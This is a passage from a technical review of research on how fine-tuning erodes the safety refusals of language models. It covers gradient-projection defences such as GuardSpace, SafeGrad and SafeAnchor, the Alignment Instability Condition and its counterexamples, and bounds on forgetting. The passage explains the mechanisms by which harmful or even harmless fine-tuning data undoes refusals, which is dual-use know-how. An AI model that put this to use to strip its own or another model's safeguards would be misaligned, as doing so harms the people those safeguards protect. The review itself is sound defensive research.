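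If a model's output is w₁w₂ and the gradient used for projection is recomputed after every small step, the weights follow the curve w₁w₂ = 1 and the output stays at 1, even though the gradient changes. Projection with fresh gradients can protect the stored outputs of any smooth model if the steps are small enough, so its success doesn't show whether the kernel is fixed. A projection computed once and never updated does test this, because it keeps working over a long run only if the relevant gradients barely change direction.

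The original OGD paper assumes that the old data are unavailable during later training, which rules out recomputing the gradients. This is less of a problem for safety, because a developer can keep a few hundred harmful requests and refusals.

### Results on image benchmarks

Doan and colleagues compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with four methods for reducing forgetting. EWC penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. A-GEM recomputes its gradients like GEM-NT, but it is faster and projects an update only if the update would increase the loss on stored examples. The table gives the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

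| Benchmark | SGD | EWC | A-GEM | OGD | PCA-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 14.88 | 3.81 | 7.29 | 9.72 | 9.11 |
| Rotated MNIST | 29.57 | 13.44 | 9.86 | 16.52 | 11.67 |
| Split MNIST | 2.02 | 2.08 | 2.82 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Split CIFAR | 22.69 | 6.56 | 31.36 | 8.27 | 5.39 |

OGD and PCA-OGD reduced forgetting on every benchmark, so gradient overlap explains a good part of the forgetting. Stored gradients worked especially well on Split CIFAR, where the kernel stabilized after one task. On Rotated MNIST, where the kernel kept changing, A-GEM did better than PCA-OGD, as one would expect if the stored gradients had become outdated.

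Comparing A-GEM with OGD doesn't isolate the effect of using fresh gradients, because A-GEM also uses loss gradients instead of output gradients and averages them into one direction. Fresh gradients also cannot explain why A-GEM forgot more than SGD on Split CIFAR. Bennani and colleagues changed only whether OGD recomputed its gradients, so their experiment is better evidence that outdated gradients caused some of the forgetting on Rotated MNIST.

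EWC forgot the least on Permuted MNIST, but its final average accuracy was 79.7%, below A-GEM's 83.4%, because it had also learned less. On Split CIFAR, PCA-OGD forgot the least and had the highest accuracy (72.7%, against 56.1% for SGD).

### Keeping activations on harmful prompts unchanged

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, describe GuardSpace, a version of LoRA fine-tuning with a fixed projection in every adapted layer. They run the original model on 520 harmful prompts, record the inputs X to each layer and compute the matrix XXᵀ. From the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, they build a projector P that maps every recorded input to zero. The layer then computes

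W′x + BAPx

where W′ is the frozen matrix and BA is the LoRA adapter. For a recorded input, Px is zero and the adapter adds nothing. The next layer therefore receives the same input as before, and so on through the network, so the model's predictions on those prompts cannot change.

GuardSpace's constraint is stricter than OGD's. The gradient of an output with respect to a layer's weights has the form gxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. A weight change that maps x to zero is perpendicular to that gradient whatever g is, so the protection doesn't depend on g staying constant or on whether the optimizer is Adam. In practice the protection is approximate, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction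 to protect general abilities during safety training, and treats eigenvalues up to 0.0005 as zero.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and used a classifier to measure the share of harmful answers to unseen malicious prompts. The share was 2.4% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on clean data, it was 8.8% with ordinary LoRA and 2.8% with GuardSpace. When 10% of the training data was harmful, it was 56.0% with LoRA and 3.6% with GuardSpace. GuardSpace did not reduce accuracy on GSM8K. With the contaminated data, accuracy was 28.0% with GuardSpace and 23.8% with LoRA. On Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, GuardSpace cut harmful answers from 30.0% to 3.2%, while accuracy fell by one point.

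GuardSpace also starts its adapters from components of the original weights that matter little for harmful prompts, but most of the protection came from the projector. Removing the projector raised harmful answers from 3.6% to 52.0%, while replacing the starting values with LoRA's usual ones raised them only to 5.2%. A projector built from 120 prompts left 24.8% of answers harmful, compared with 4% to 6% for one built from more than about 220. This fits the idea that projection protects safety on unseen requests only if the stored directions cover the ones those requests use.

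### Recomputing the safety gradient at every step

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes a safety gradient at every step from a set of 100 safety examples. If this gradient conflicts with the gradient of the new task, the method removes the conflicting part from the task gradient. It then adds the safety gradient to the update.

The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 on harmless data and fell to −0.16 on entirely harmful data. At a cosine of −0.16, projection removes only 2.6% of the squared length of the task gradient, so it should hardly slow learning. With Gemma-3-4B-IT and a version of SST-2 with 25% harmful examples, SafeGrad reduced harmful answers from 53.8% to 4.2%, while accuracy on SST-2 stayed at about 94%. In a separate comparison of resource use, it used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning.

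It isn't clear how much of this came from projection. The safety loss measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, so the loss and its gradient are both zero at the start. SafeGrad therefore has no safety gradient to project against until the predictions drift, and the added safety gradient then pulls them back. Yi and colleagues also tested a version that trains on refusals with ordinary cross-entropy loss. With 20% harmful data, 11.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with 32.7% when refusals were mixed into the training data. But this comparison doesn't isolate projection, because SafeGrad uses a safety gradient at every step with the same weight as the task gradient, whereas only about one example in eleven in the mixed data was a refusal. Testing the added safety gradient without projection would show how much each part contributes.

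### Fixed and updated projections compared

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) is the closest match to PCA-OGD. It computes the Fisher information matrix of the LoRA weights from 500 safety examples and keeps the eigenvectors that explain 90% of its variance, about eight per layer. These eigenvectors are the leading directions of the log-probability gradients, and training projects each update away from them. After each new task, the method recomputes the directions at the current weights and merges them with the old ones.

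Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on medicine, law and code in turn, with three passes over 5,000 examples for each. The safety score, which was 91.4 before this training, averages truthfulness, lack of bias and the rate of refusing harmful requests. The other column is average performance on the three new tasks.

| Method | Safety | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
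| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Full method | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Full method, directions never recomputed | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Projection again provided most of the benefit. Recomputing the directions added another 5.1 points, so the original directions lost some, but not most, of their value. However, the version that never recomputed them still had a penalty for changing predictions on safety examples and, if safety fell too far, a short round of retraining on those examples. Both safeguards use the current weights, so they could have hidden some of the damage from outdated directions.

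Guo and colleagues also found that the safety directions after all three tasks had an average cosine of 0.82 with the original ones. They describe the change as smooth, and 0.82 is far above the 0.006 expected for random directions, but it corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees. After a turn of that size, a movement perpendicular to the original direction can have up to 57% of its length along the new one. LoRA itself may cause some of the turning, because its A matrix has no gradient at first and the original safety directions therefore have no component in A's parameters.

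The higher safety score for relaxed projection is surprising, because relaxed projection keeps part of the overlap that strict projection removes. One possible reason is that strict projection makes the weights move further to learn the same task. If the old gradient is (1, 0) and a new example has gradient (0.71, 0.71), raising the output on the new example by 1 takes a movement of length 1 without projection and 1.41 with strict projection. The extra length does no harm if the kernel is fixed, but if it isn't, the gradients can change direction more over a longer movement.

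### Freezing weights instead of directions

Another approach is to freeze the weights that matter most for safety. This works poorly if a safety direction is spread over many weights. If a direction has equal entries on 100 weights, freezing ten of them removes only 10% of its squared length. If the coordinates were rotated so that the direction lay along a single axis, freezing one coefficient would remove it completely.

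Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They rotated each weight matrix into coordinates based on the layer's inputs for harmful prompts and refusals, then froze the 10% of coefficients with the largest safety gradients. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and tested it with harmful requests, most of them disguised by jailbreak methods. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed to refuse 20.8% of these requests and had 41.2% accuracy on GSM8K. The figures were 9.2% and 40.4% after freezing important weights in the original coordinates, and 6.9% and 39.0% after freezing in the rotated ones.

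Most of the benefit therefore did not require the rotation. Freezing only 1% of the rotated coefficients worked about as well as freezing 10%, which suggests the rotation did concentrate the relevant gradients. However, Kim and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each method to balance safety and accuracy, and these different rates could explain part of the differences in results.

### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

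Projection would be simplest if safety depended on a small part of the weights that other abilities do not use. Some evidence suggests it does. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) found that removing about 3% of a chat model's weights compromised safety with little effect on its general abilities. *LSSF*, a method for restoring lost safety, relies on a low-rank safety subspace that reportedly stays stable during fine-tuning and is separate from general abilities.

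Pruning identifies the weights that current refusals depend on, but not which updates will damage those refusals. Fine-tuning can break a refusal without changing those weights, by changing others that affect the same output. In tests by Kim and colleagues, an earlier method that freezes safety-critical neurons left Llama-2-7B-Chat less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did. With that method, 27.2% of harmful requests succeeded.

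Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that no separate safety subspace exists. They studied five Llama and Qwen models and took the leading directions of the weight changes from alignment or safety training. When they kept only the part of a fine-tuning update along these directions, useful updates were more useful and harmful updates more harmful than when they kept an equal amount along random directions. Weight changes from harmful fine-tuning also overlapped more with those from useful fine-tuning than with those from alignment.

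In their most direct test of removal, they fine-tuned models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the final update that lay along the alignment directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Removing the alignment directions hurt mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness by about the same amount. They conclude that subspace-based defences must sacrifice usefulness for safety.

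This conclusion is too broad because Ponkshe and colleagues removed part of the update after training, when further training could no longer compensate. In the example with old gradient (1, 0) and new gradient (0.71, 0.71), ordinary training moves the weights by (0.71, 0.71). Deleting the first entry of this update afterwards protects the old output but leaves only half of the gain on the new one. Projecting during training protects the old output equally well, and the weights keep moving along the second axis until the new example is fully learned. This may explain why GuardSpace and SafeGrad lost so little accuracy.

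Their directions also differ from the ones OGD would remove. They come from differences between weight matrices, and deleting one from a matrix deletes a direction for every input to that layer, whereas OGD removes a single direction in weight space for each stored output. The kernel account requires only that enough directions remain to learn the new task after OGD removes the refusals' gradients. With billions of weights and a few hundred stored gradients, this condition is usually easy to meet unless the new task contradicts the refusals themselves. The account doesn't require a separate safety subspace, because harmless data can damage refusals to first order only if the gradients overlap.

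### What partial success shows about the kernel

The success of these methods is good evidence that much of safety erosion occurs along directions that can be identified from safety examples. It is much weaker evidence that the kernel stays fixed, because SafeGrad recomputes its gradient at every step and GuardSpace would protect its stored prompts even if the kernel changed completely. The most direct evidence on whether the kernel stays fixed comes from SafeAnchor without recomputed directions. That result suggests that the relevant gradients change direction substantially over three tasks, but that the original directions remain somewhat useful.

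When fixed projection partly fails, the cause is equally unclear, because the kernel may have changed or the stored examples may not have covered the test requests. Tracking refusal margins on stored and new requests would separate these explanations. If the margins fall only on the new requests, poor coverage is the likely cause. If they also fall on the stored requests under plain gradient descent with strict projection, even with smaller steps, the gradients must have changed during training.

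## How curvature can erode safety when the first gradient looks harmless

Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can erode safety even when the new data's average gradient initially has no component along the directions refusals depend on, because the curvature of the new task's loss can later turn the training path towards those directions. Checking only the initial gradient and then training normally takes less computation than projection, but it can therefore give a developer false reassurance. Their theory predicts damage that starts slowly and grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. They present this as a failure of first-order accounts, but a model with an exactly fixed kernel can behave the same way.

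### Why a random update should miss the safety directions

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability of ideal answers to safety-relevant prompts. Near the starting weights w₀, a weight change Δ lowers it by about

safety loss ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix for those answers. Suppose the model has n weights, and Δ has length η and a random direction. The expected safety loss is then

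η² × (sum of the eigenvalues of F) / 2n

If only k directions have non-negligible eigenvalues in a model with n weights, a random update has on average k/n of its squared length along them. With seven billion weights and 100 such directions, that is one part in 70 million, so narrow fine-tuning should almost never damage refusals.

This argument holds the total length of the update fixed. If each weight instead moves by a typical amount σ, then η² equals nσ², n cancels, and the expected loss is ½σ² times the sum of the eigenvalues. So having many weights doesn't by itself make random changes harmless. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, study a training method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score best. About 30 random changes at a time were enough to fine-tune models with billions of weights. The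 method could not work if such changes had no measurable effect. They attribute its success to a small set of high-curvature dimensions that account for most of the improvement.

Real updates are not random, because gradient descent follows the gradients of the new data, which come from the same network, the same language and often the same prompt format as the gradients of refusals. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) compared the curvature of the loss along a task's gradient with its curvature along 64 random directions in seven models. The curvature was larger in magnitude along the task's gradient, although it was sometimes negative, and the ratio between the two was sensitive to small denominators.

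Springer and colleagues reject the random-update model because harmless data often damages refusals within a few steps and the damage varies so much between tasks. They blame the model's assumptions that updates are random and that F stays fixed, mainly the second. But dropping the assumption of random updates is enough to explain this evidence, because in a fixed-kernel model trained on real data, the update can overlap with the safety directions from the first step.

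Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *AsFT*, appear to give more direct evidence against the idea that orthogonal updates are safe. They define an alignment direction as the difference between the weights of an aligned model and an unaligned one, and find that perturbations orthogonal to it rapidly compromise safety. However, refusals may be most sensitive to a different direction, and a perturbation orthogonal to the alignment direction can still have a large component along that one. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, describe safety as one of several basins that fine-tuning creates in weight space, each inside a larger basin of basic capability. The safety basin could be wide in most directions and narrow in a few, as assumed in the random-update argument.

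### The Alignment Instability Condition

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at w₀, taken over the whole dataset, and let H be the Hessian of that loss. Let P be the projection onto the k leading eigenvectors of F, which span the safety subspace. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The k leading eigenvalues of F are all at least some positive λ, and the remaining ones add up to at most a small number ε.
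- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient has almost no component in the safety subspace: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- **Curvature coupling.** The vector Hg has a substantial component there: ‖F^(1/2)PHg‖ ≥ γ, for some positive γ.

Hg matters because it is the acceleration of the weights at the start of training. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights have velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes at the rate H × (−g), so the velocity changes at the rate Hg. Expanding the path to second order in training time t gives

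w(t) − w₀ = −tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³)

If the condition holds, the first term nearly misses the safety subspace and the second does not.

Springer and colleagues then prove two theorems. One bounds the damage that a given movement causes:

safety loss ≥ ½‖F^(1/2)P(w − w₀)‖² − O(‖w − w₀‖³)

The other bounds the movement itself, with a constant C that depends on F:

‖F^(1/2)P(w(t) − w₀)‖ ≥ ½γt² − Cεt − O(t³)

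Squaring the leading term of the second bound and substituting the result into the first gives the paper's fourth-power law, a safety loss of at least about γ²t⁴/8.

If the first gradient already has a component of size c in the safety subspace, movement in that subspace grows as ct and the safety loss grows as t². Doubling the length of a short run then quadruples the damage, whereas under the fourth-power law it multiplies the damage by 16. Fourth-power damage is also much harder to notice early, because a tenth of the way through a short run it is one ten-thousandth of its final size, compared with one hundredth for quadratic damage.

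These powers apply to the average safety loss, which is quadratic in the movement of the weights. A refusal margin changes, to first order, in proportion to that movement, so it should fall as t² when the first gradient has no component in the safety subspace and as t when it has one. Springer and colleagues also use their law to explain why safety seems to fail suddenly, but a steady fall in margins can look just as sudden.

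### A linear model with the same onset

Springer and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that a static, first-order analysis cannot explain the loss of alignment seen in practice. A linear model with two weights (not an example from their paper) shows why.

The model's safety output has gradient (1, 0), so only the first weight affects it. The new task has two examples, with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −2) and residuals 1 and −1. Training uses squared loss on both examples together. Because the model is linear, these gradients never change.

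- The first update is proportional to 1 × (1, 1) − 1 × (1, −2) = (0, 3). It misses the safety direction completely.
- The Hessian of the loss has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 5), and g is (0, −3). The acceleration Hg is therefore (3, −15).
- Movement along the safety direction starts as 1.5t². When the model has fitted both examples, the weights have moved by (1/3, 2/3), so the safety output has changed by 1/3.

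The model meets all three parts of the condition, with one sensitive direction, no initial overlap and γ = 3. The leading term of its safety loss at small t is 1.125t⁴, which equals the theoretical value γ²t⁴/8.

The two new examples initially push the safety output in opposite directions with equal force. Moving along (0, 3) reduces the error on the second example twice as fast as on the first, so after a short time t the residuals are about 1 − 3t and −1 + 6t. They no longer cancel, and their sum of 3t pushes the weights along the safety direction even though the features have not changed.

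The kernel formula for forgetting predicts the final drift of 1/3 from the start. The kernel values between the safety output and the two new examples are both 1, and multiplying them by the inverse of the new examples' kernel matrix and then by the residuals gives 1/3. The average gradient is perpendicular to the safety direction, but the two separate gradients span the whole plane, which includes that direction. The overlap matrix describes this subspace, so its only nonzero cosine is 1. A fourth-power onset therefore does not prove that feature learning occurred.

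"First-order" has two meanings here. Extrapolating the first gradient in a straight line is first-order in training time, and it fails in this example. The linearized model, which is first-order in the weights, follows the whole curved path exactly.

The exact solution also shows that the fourth-power law applies only briefly. Each time in the table is double the previous one, so under a pure fourth-power law the squared change would grow by a factor of 16 from row to row.

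| Training time | Change in safety output | Squared change | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0033 | 0.00001 | |
| 0.1 | 0.0120 | 0.00014 | 12.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.0385 | 0.0015 | 10.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.1035 | 0.0107 | 7.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2095 | 0.0439 | 4.1 |

Between times 0.4 and 0.8 the damage grows almost quadratically, even though the first gradient had no overlap. A researcher who measured safety only a few times during a run could easily confuse this case with one where the first gradient did overlap.

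Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, also start from the subspace of new gradients instead of their average. For lazy fine-tuning with squared loss, they prove that the average squared drift on other inputs is at least a constant times

(overlap × length of the initial residual / largest singular value of the new gradients)²

The overlap here is how sensitive the other outputs are to weight movement in the direction that affects them least, among all directions in the new gradients' subspace. In the two-weight example the overlap is zero because the safety output ignores the second weight, so the bound guarantees no drift, although the actual drift is 1/3. The bound also weakens as the fine-tuning dataset grows. Still, it shows that a nearly fixed kernel can guarantee drift, and that keeping the weights close to their starting values does not prevent it. In tests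 on linear and simple nonlinear models, drift followed this overlap and not the distance between inputs.

Springer and colleagues say that a fixed projection must eventually fail, but their theorem describes ordinary training. In the linear two-weight model, a fixed projection that deletes the first component of every update would keep the safety output constant for the whole run, though some error on the new examples would remain.

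### A curved model that meets the condition without damage

The derivation of the fourth-power law from the two theorems has a gap. The first theorem allows an error proportional to the cube of the distance moved. The weights initially move at a constant speed, so this error can be as large as a multiple of t³, which exceeds any multiple of t⁴ at short enough times. The error is zero in a linear model with squared loss, and the law holds there, but the law can fail in a curved model, as another two-weight example (also not from the paper) shows.

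The weights a and b start at zero. The refusal margin is s = (1 + a)² − b². The new task has one example, with output b(1 + a), target 1 and squared loss. At the start, the gradient of s is (2, 0), the first update is along (0, 1), and Hg is (1, −1), so all three parts of the condition hold. By the end of training, a rises to 0.27.

The refusal margin nevertheless stays at exactly 1, because the gradient of s, (2(1 + a), −2b), is perpendicular to the gradient of the new output, (b, 1 + a), for all a and b. The path turns towards the original safety direction, but the safety direction also turns, and the two effects cancel.

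In an appendix, Springer and colleagues extend their result to a safety subspace that rotates. This version excludes our example because it requires γ to exceed a bound on the effect of the rotation. But they describe the rotation as adding only constant factors and lower-order corrections, whereas in our example it cancels the whole effect.

### Separating the kernel's contribution

One can split the initial acceleration of any safety output s into three terms. Let the rows of G be the gradients of the new outputs, rᵢ their residuals and Hᵢ their Hessians, and let Hₛ be the Hessian of s. For squared loss,

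acceleration of s = ∇s · GᵀGg − Σᵢ rᵢ(∇s · Hᵢg) + gᵀHₛg

The first term uses only gradients at the starting weights, so a fixed kernel predicts it. The second comes from changes in the new outputs' gradients, and the third from changes in the gradient of s. The terms are 3, 0 and 0 in the linear example and 0, 2 and −2 in the curved one.

The coupling in the Alignment Instability Condition combines the first two terms and omits the third. We therefore cannot tell from a large γ whether training changes the features, or even whether it damages safety. For cross-entropy, the first term also includes the curvature of the softmax, but that term still depends only on the starting gradients and probabilities.

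Springer and colleagues did not measure curvature coupling, and they say the derivative of the gradient takes too much compute to calculate. That is true of the full Hessian, which has a row and a column for every weight, but the condition needs only the product Hg. One can approximate Hg by computing the gradient at w₀ and again after a tiny step along g, then dividing the difference by the step size. Comparing the result with the acceleration in a linearized model would show how much of the coupling a fixed kernel explains.

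### Other limits of the theory

The theory assumes a perfectly aligned start, meaning that the model's answers to safety prompts already have exactly the ideal probabilities. This makes the gradient of the safety loss zero, so that the loss is quadratic in the movement. In the linear example, suppose the safety output starts 0.1 away from its target and drifts further away. Its squared error is then about

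(0.1 + 1.5t²)² = 0.01 + 0.3t² + 2.25t⁴

and the t² term dominates at first. If the output drifts towards its target instead, safety initially improves. An appendix replaces perfect alignment with an inequality that must hold for small movements in every direction. That still requires a zero safety gradient, because otherwise a small movement in some direction would improve safety and violate the inequality.

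The law also applies only to runs that are long enough for ½γt² to exceed Cεt and short enough for the expansion to remain accurate. The range of training times that meets both conditions may be narrow or empty. In the linear example, where ε is zero, 1.5t² already overstates the movement by about a quarter at t = 0.1.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested a similar quadratic approximation on language models fine-tuned on code. It compared the pre-training loss after fine-tuning with the loss predicted by a second-order expansion for the actual weight change. The two agreed closely at low fine-tuning learning rates, but at higher rates the expansion increasingly overestimated the damage. The experiment measured general language ability, not safety, but the result is a reason to doubt that a quadratic lower bound holds for large updates.

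Real training also differs from the smooth path in the theorems. With a batch size of one, the first step in the linear example would follow (1, 1) or (−1, 2) and change the safety output immediately. Adam can turn a gradient perpendicular to the safety subspace into an update with a component inside that subspace.

Springer and colleagues' experiments test only parts of the theory. They found that the eigenvalues of F fell off sharply, but they estimated F from only 100 safe answers, so at most 100 eigenvalues could be nonzero for any model. The decline among the leading eigenvalues is better evidence that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions. Their other test, the Overlap Score, uses the total weight change, so it cannot separate movement due to curvature from movement along the first gradient. They also scored safety only before and after fine-tuning, so they have no measurements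 in between to test the fourth-power prediction.

### Follow-up work

Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Springer, restate the theory more cautiously in an abstract listed under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. The original paper calls the loss of alignment structurally inevitable under the condition, whereas the new abstract says that static first-order protection "can fail". The new abstract still describes the three properties as sufficient to guarantee degradation, which the curved example contradicts unless the condition also limits how fast the safety subspace turns.

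*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* measured curvature directly in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The model was first fine-tuned on mixtures of new data and pre-training data, then trained again on pre-training data, which tends to erase what fine-tuning taught it. At each step of this second phase, the paper split the change in the fine-tuning loss into a first-order and a second-order term. The second-order term mattered more when the mixture had contained a larger share of new data. The abstract concludes that curvature can erase fine-tuned behaviour even when the gradients don't conflict.

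This supports a role for curvature in forgetting but does not test curvature coupling, because the second-order term describes the loss on the behaviour being erased, while coupling concerns the loss on the new data. A second-order term also does not require feature learning. In the linear example, the safety loss starts with zero gradient, so all of the damage is second-order in the weights even though the kernel never changes.

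Other measurements suggest that the safety subspace itself changes. *ASCENT* (2026), a fine-tuning method that protects safety, tracks the leading components of the safety gradient. These components stayed stable for several steps and then changed gradually, so the method recomputes them periodically. *When Safety Routing Breaks* finds that safety training makes the Fisher matrix for safety flatter than in the baseline model, and that fine-tuning on harmless data sharpens it again in the late MLP modules, which transform each token's internal representation separately.

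Neither result isolates a change in the kernel, because safety gradients also contain residuals and the Fisher matrix also depends on the softmax probabilities. If there are two possible opening tokens and the chance of refusal falls from 98% to 50%, the Fisher matrix for that choice becomes about thirteen times larger, even when the score gradients stay the same. This could explain why confident refusals look flat and why the matrix sharpens as they weaken. It less easily explains why the sharpening is concentrated in late layers, which may mean that the gradients themselves changed.

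Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, find that a quadratic form in the Fisher matrix F, ½ΔᵀFΔ, closely predicts the loss of alignment from a given weight change Δ. Across 30 tasks on LLaMA-3-8B, its predictions matched the measured loss with an R² of 0.991. Such a close match would be surprising if changes in F had mattered much in those runs, although differences in the size of the updates could account for part of it. Like the Overlap Score, the formula needs the final weight change, so it cannot forecast the loss from the starting kernel alone.

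## Whether measurements at the start of a run predict forgetting

The formulas that match forgetting most closely require the final weights, which a developer has only after training. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested whether measurements made before a run can predict what the model will forget. Their first-order approximation was almost perfect for small changes to the weights, but five forecasts they built on it failed. It worked better for identifying facts that the model is very unlikely to forget.

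### Rehearsing a fine-tuning run

Su and Zhang fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. In the main version, the first stage taught 320 made-up facts, each linking an invented entity to one of four labels, and the second taught 128 new ones. They tracked 64 of the original facts, asking about each in wording absent from the training data. In another version, the 64 tracked facts were true ones the model already knew, and training rewrote 256 facts about other subjects. The runs used rank-8 LoRA. The stage that could cause forgetting used SGD for 40 or 80 steps, with a cap on each gradient's norm.

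A fact's margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable of the three alternatives, so it closely resembles the refusal margin. A fact counts as forgotten if its margin is below zero at any of the checks made every ten steps.

From each starting point, Su and Zhang trained the model once as a reference run. They then made test runs, usually 32, each with the batches in a different random order. To predict the effect of batch order, they took the eight leading directions of the margin gradients of 16 protected facts at the starting weights. At a chosen step s of the reference run, they moved the weights by 0.02 along one of these directions, replayed the rest of the run and measured the margin at a later step t. They repeated this with a movement of −0.02. The difference between the two margins, divided by 0.04, is a response coefficient. For example, margins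 of 0.71 and 0.69 give a coefficient of 0.5. The eight coefficients form a vector q(t, s), and the approximation predicts that a small weight change u at step s changes the margin at step t by q(t, s) · u.

This method uses much more information than a forecast from the starting kernel would. It linearizes around a complete reference run, which already shows roughly how training moves each margin, so it only has to predict how a different batch order would change the result. A forecast from the starting kernel would have to predict the training path as well.

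### Accurate for small changes, wrong over a whole run

Across 15 runs on six models, the predicted and measured changes in the margins correlated at 0.974 to 0.998 for new combinations of the eight gradient directions. With random directions instead, the correlation was 0.057, because the margins changed so little that numerical noise hid the effect.

Su and Zhang built five forecasts on this approximation, fixed a criterion for success before each test, and saw all five fail:

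- They predicted each fact's probability of being forgotten. The average error was 6 percentage points, against a limit of 5, and every error was a false alarm.
- They expected the forgetting rate to change by 14.5 points when they rotated the random noise added to the updates. It changed by 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 10.5.
- A measure of how much the response coefficients drift had ranked facts by forecast error with an average correlation of 0.64. On 128 new facts the correlation was 0.08.
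- They predicted that two runs with the same margins on the protected facts would have the same range of possible futures. The futures differed (p = 0.00035).
- A two-dimensional projection of the gradients predicted how far runs would diverge, but not in which direction.

Some of these failures are weaker evidence against a linear account than others. The first forecast missed only narrowly, and the fourth would fail even in an exactly linear model. Two sets of weights can give the same margins on the old facts but different errors on the new data, and training would then change them differently.

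Su and Zhang's main explanation is that the weights move too far for the approximation to be reliable. On Qwen3-0.6B, they had checked it for weight changes up to a length of 0.080, where its relative error was already 37%. The median margin was 0.71 and the median length of the response vector was 0.50, so forgetting a fact takes a movement of about 0.71/0.50, or 1.4, which is about 18 times the largest change they had checked. Random differences between batches alone move the weights by about 0.77 over 40 steps, so every run leaves the region where they knew the approximation to work. The figure of 1.4 is only a linear estimate, and a fact whose coefficients grow during training would need less movement.

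They also prove that two smooth systems can match exactly within a region and still have completely different probabilities of forgetting once training leaves it. Real networks may be more predictable than the systems in the proof, but no measurement inside the region can establish that.

### Bounding the chance of forgetting

Su and Zhang then asked for an upper limit on the probability that a margin ever falls to a boundary of 0.01, just above zero. The limit depends on two quantities that they compute for each fact before the test runs. The first, a, is the lowest margin on the reference run minus 0.01, so it measures the distance to the boundary. The second, R, measures how much the response coefficients change:

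R = 2ηG × max over t of Σ w(s) ‖q(t, s) − q(T, s)‖

Here η is the learning rate, G is the cap on gradient length, T is the last step, and w(s) is the number of steps between measurements. The sum runs over the measured steps s before t. R is the largest error that using the final coefficients at every earlier time could cause, in the same units as the margin.

If R is smaller than a, the complete bound on the probability is

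exp(−(a − R)² / (2[V + c(a − R)/3]))

where V is twice the estimated variance of the margin due to batch order, and c is the most that one step can change the margin. The formula comes from Freedman's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random steps with zero average can wander. The simplified bound sets R to zero. With a = 0.6, V = 0.02 and c = 0.02, for example, the simplified bound is 0.06%. The complete bound is 2.9% if R is 0.2 and 13% if R is 0.3, and it gives no guarantee if R is 0.6 or more.

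Su and Zhang certify a fact if its bound is below 5%. The table covers 112 conditions, which differ in model, data, learning rate or random seed. A trial is one certified fact in one test run, and a violation means that the model forgot some fact significantly more often than that fact's bound allowed. The worst-case bound replaces the variance V with the largest value that the gradient cap permits.

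| Rule | Facts certified | Conditions with a violation | Trials | Times forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified bound | 81.0% | 14 | 118,928 | 344 |
| Complete bound | 23.8% | 0 | 34,256 | 0 |
| Worst-case bound | 17.3% | 0 | 24,688 | 0 |
| Every fact with R below a | 31.0% | 0 | 44,976 | 0 |

The simplified bound failed on 34 facts, and R was at least as large as a for all of them. The last row suggests that the formula avoids failures mainly by comparing R with a, and that the rest of the formula mainly excludes more facts. R also adds information beyond the margin. A rule that used only a fact's distance to the boundary, with a threshold of 0.66, certified about 13% of facts, and the model still forgot certified facts five times.

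The percentages exclude the roughly one third of protected facts that the model got wrong in at least one check on the reference run. The complete bound certified about 15% of all protected facts. Most facts with R > a survived every test run, so the bound also rejected many safe facts.

Finding no violations in any single condition is weak evidence, because with 32 test runs, a fact with a bound of 5% counts as a violation only if the model forgets it in at least eight. Finding none in 34,256 pooled trials is much stronger evidence, although many trials share a starting point and are not independent. Su and Zhang noticed the pattern in R only after seeing some of the results, so they preregistered tests on 43 new conditions. The complete bound held in all of them. The simplified bound failed on three facts, all with R at least a, which is too few to establish where failures occur. The new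 tests were necessary because an earlier rule that had worked on all the old conditions failed on new starting points.

The measurements took about as much computation as 38 test runs for a 40-step run and 68 for an 80-step run. A developer who plans to fine-tune once would do better to train the model and test it. The bound is useful mainly when many people will fine-tune the same model on the same data.

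### Whether a large R means that the kernel changed

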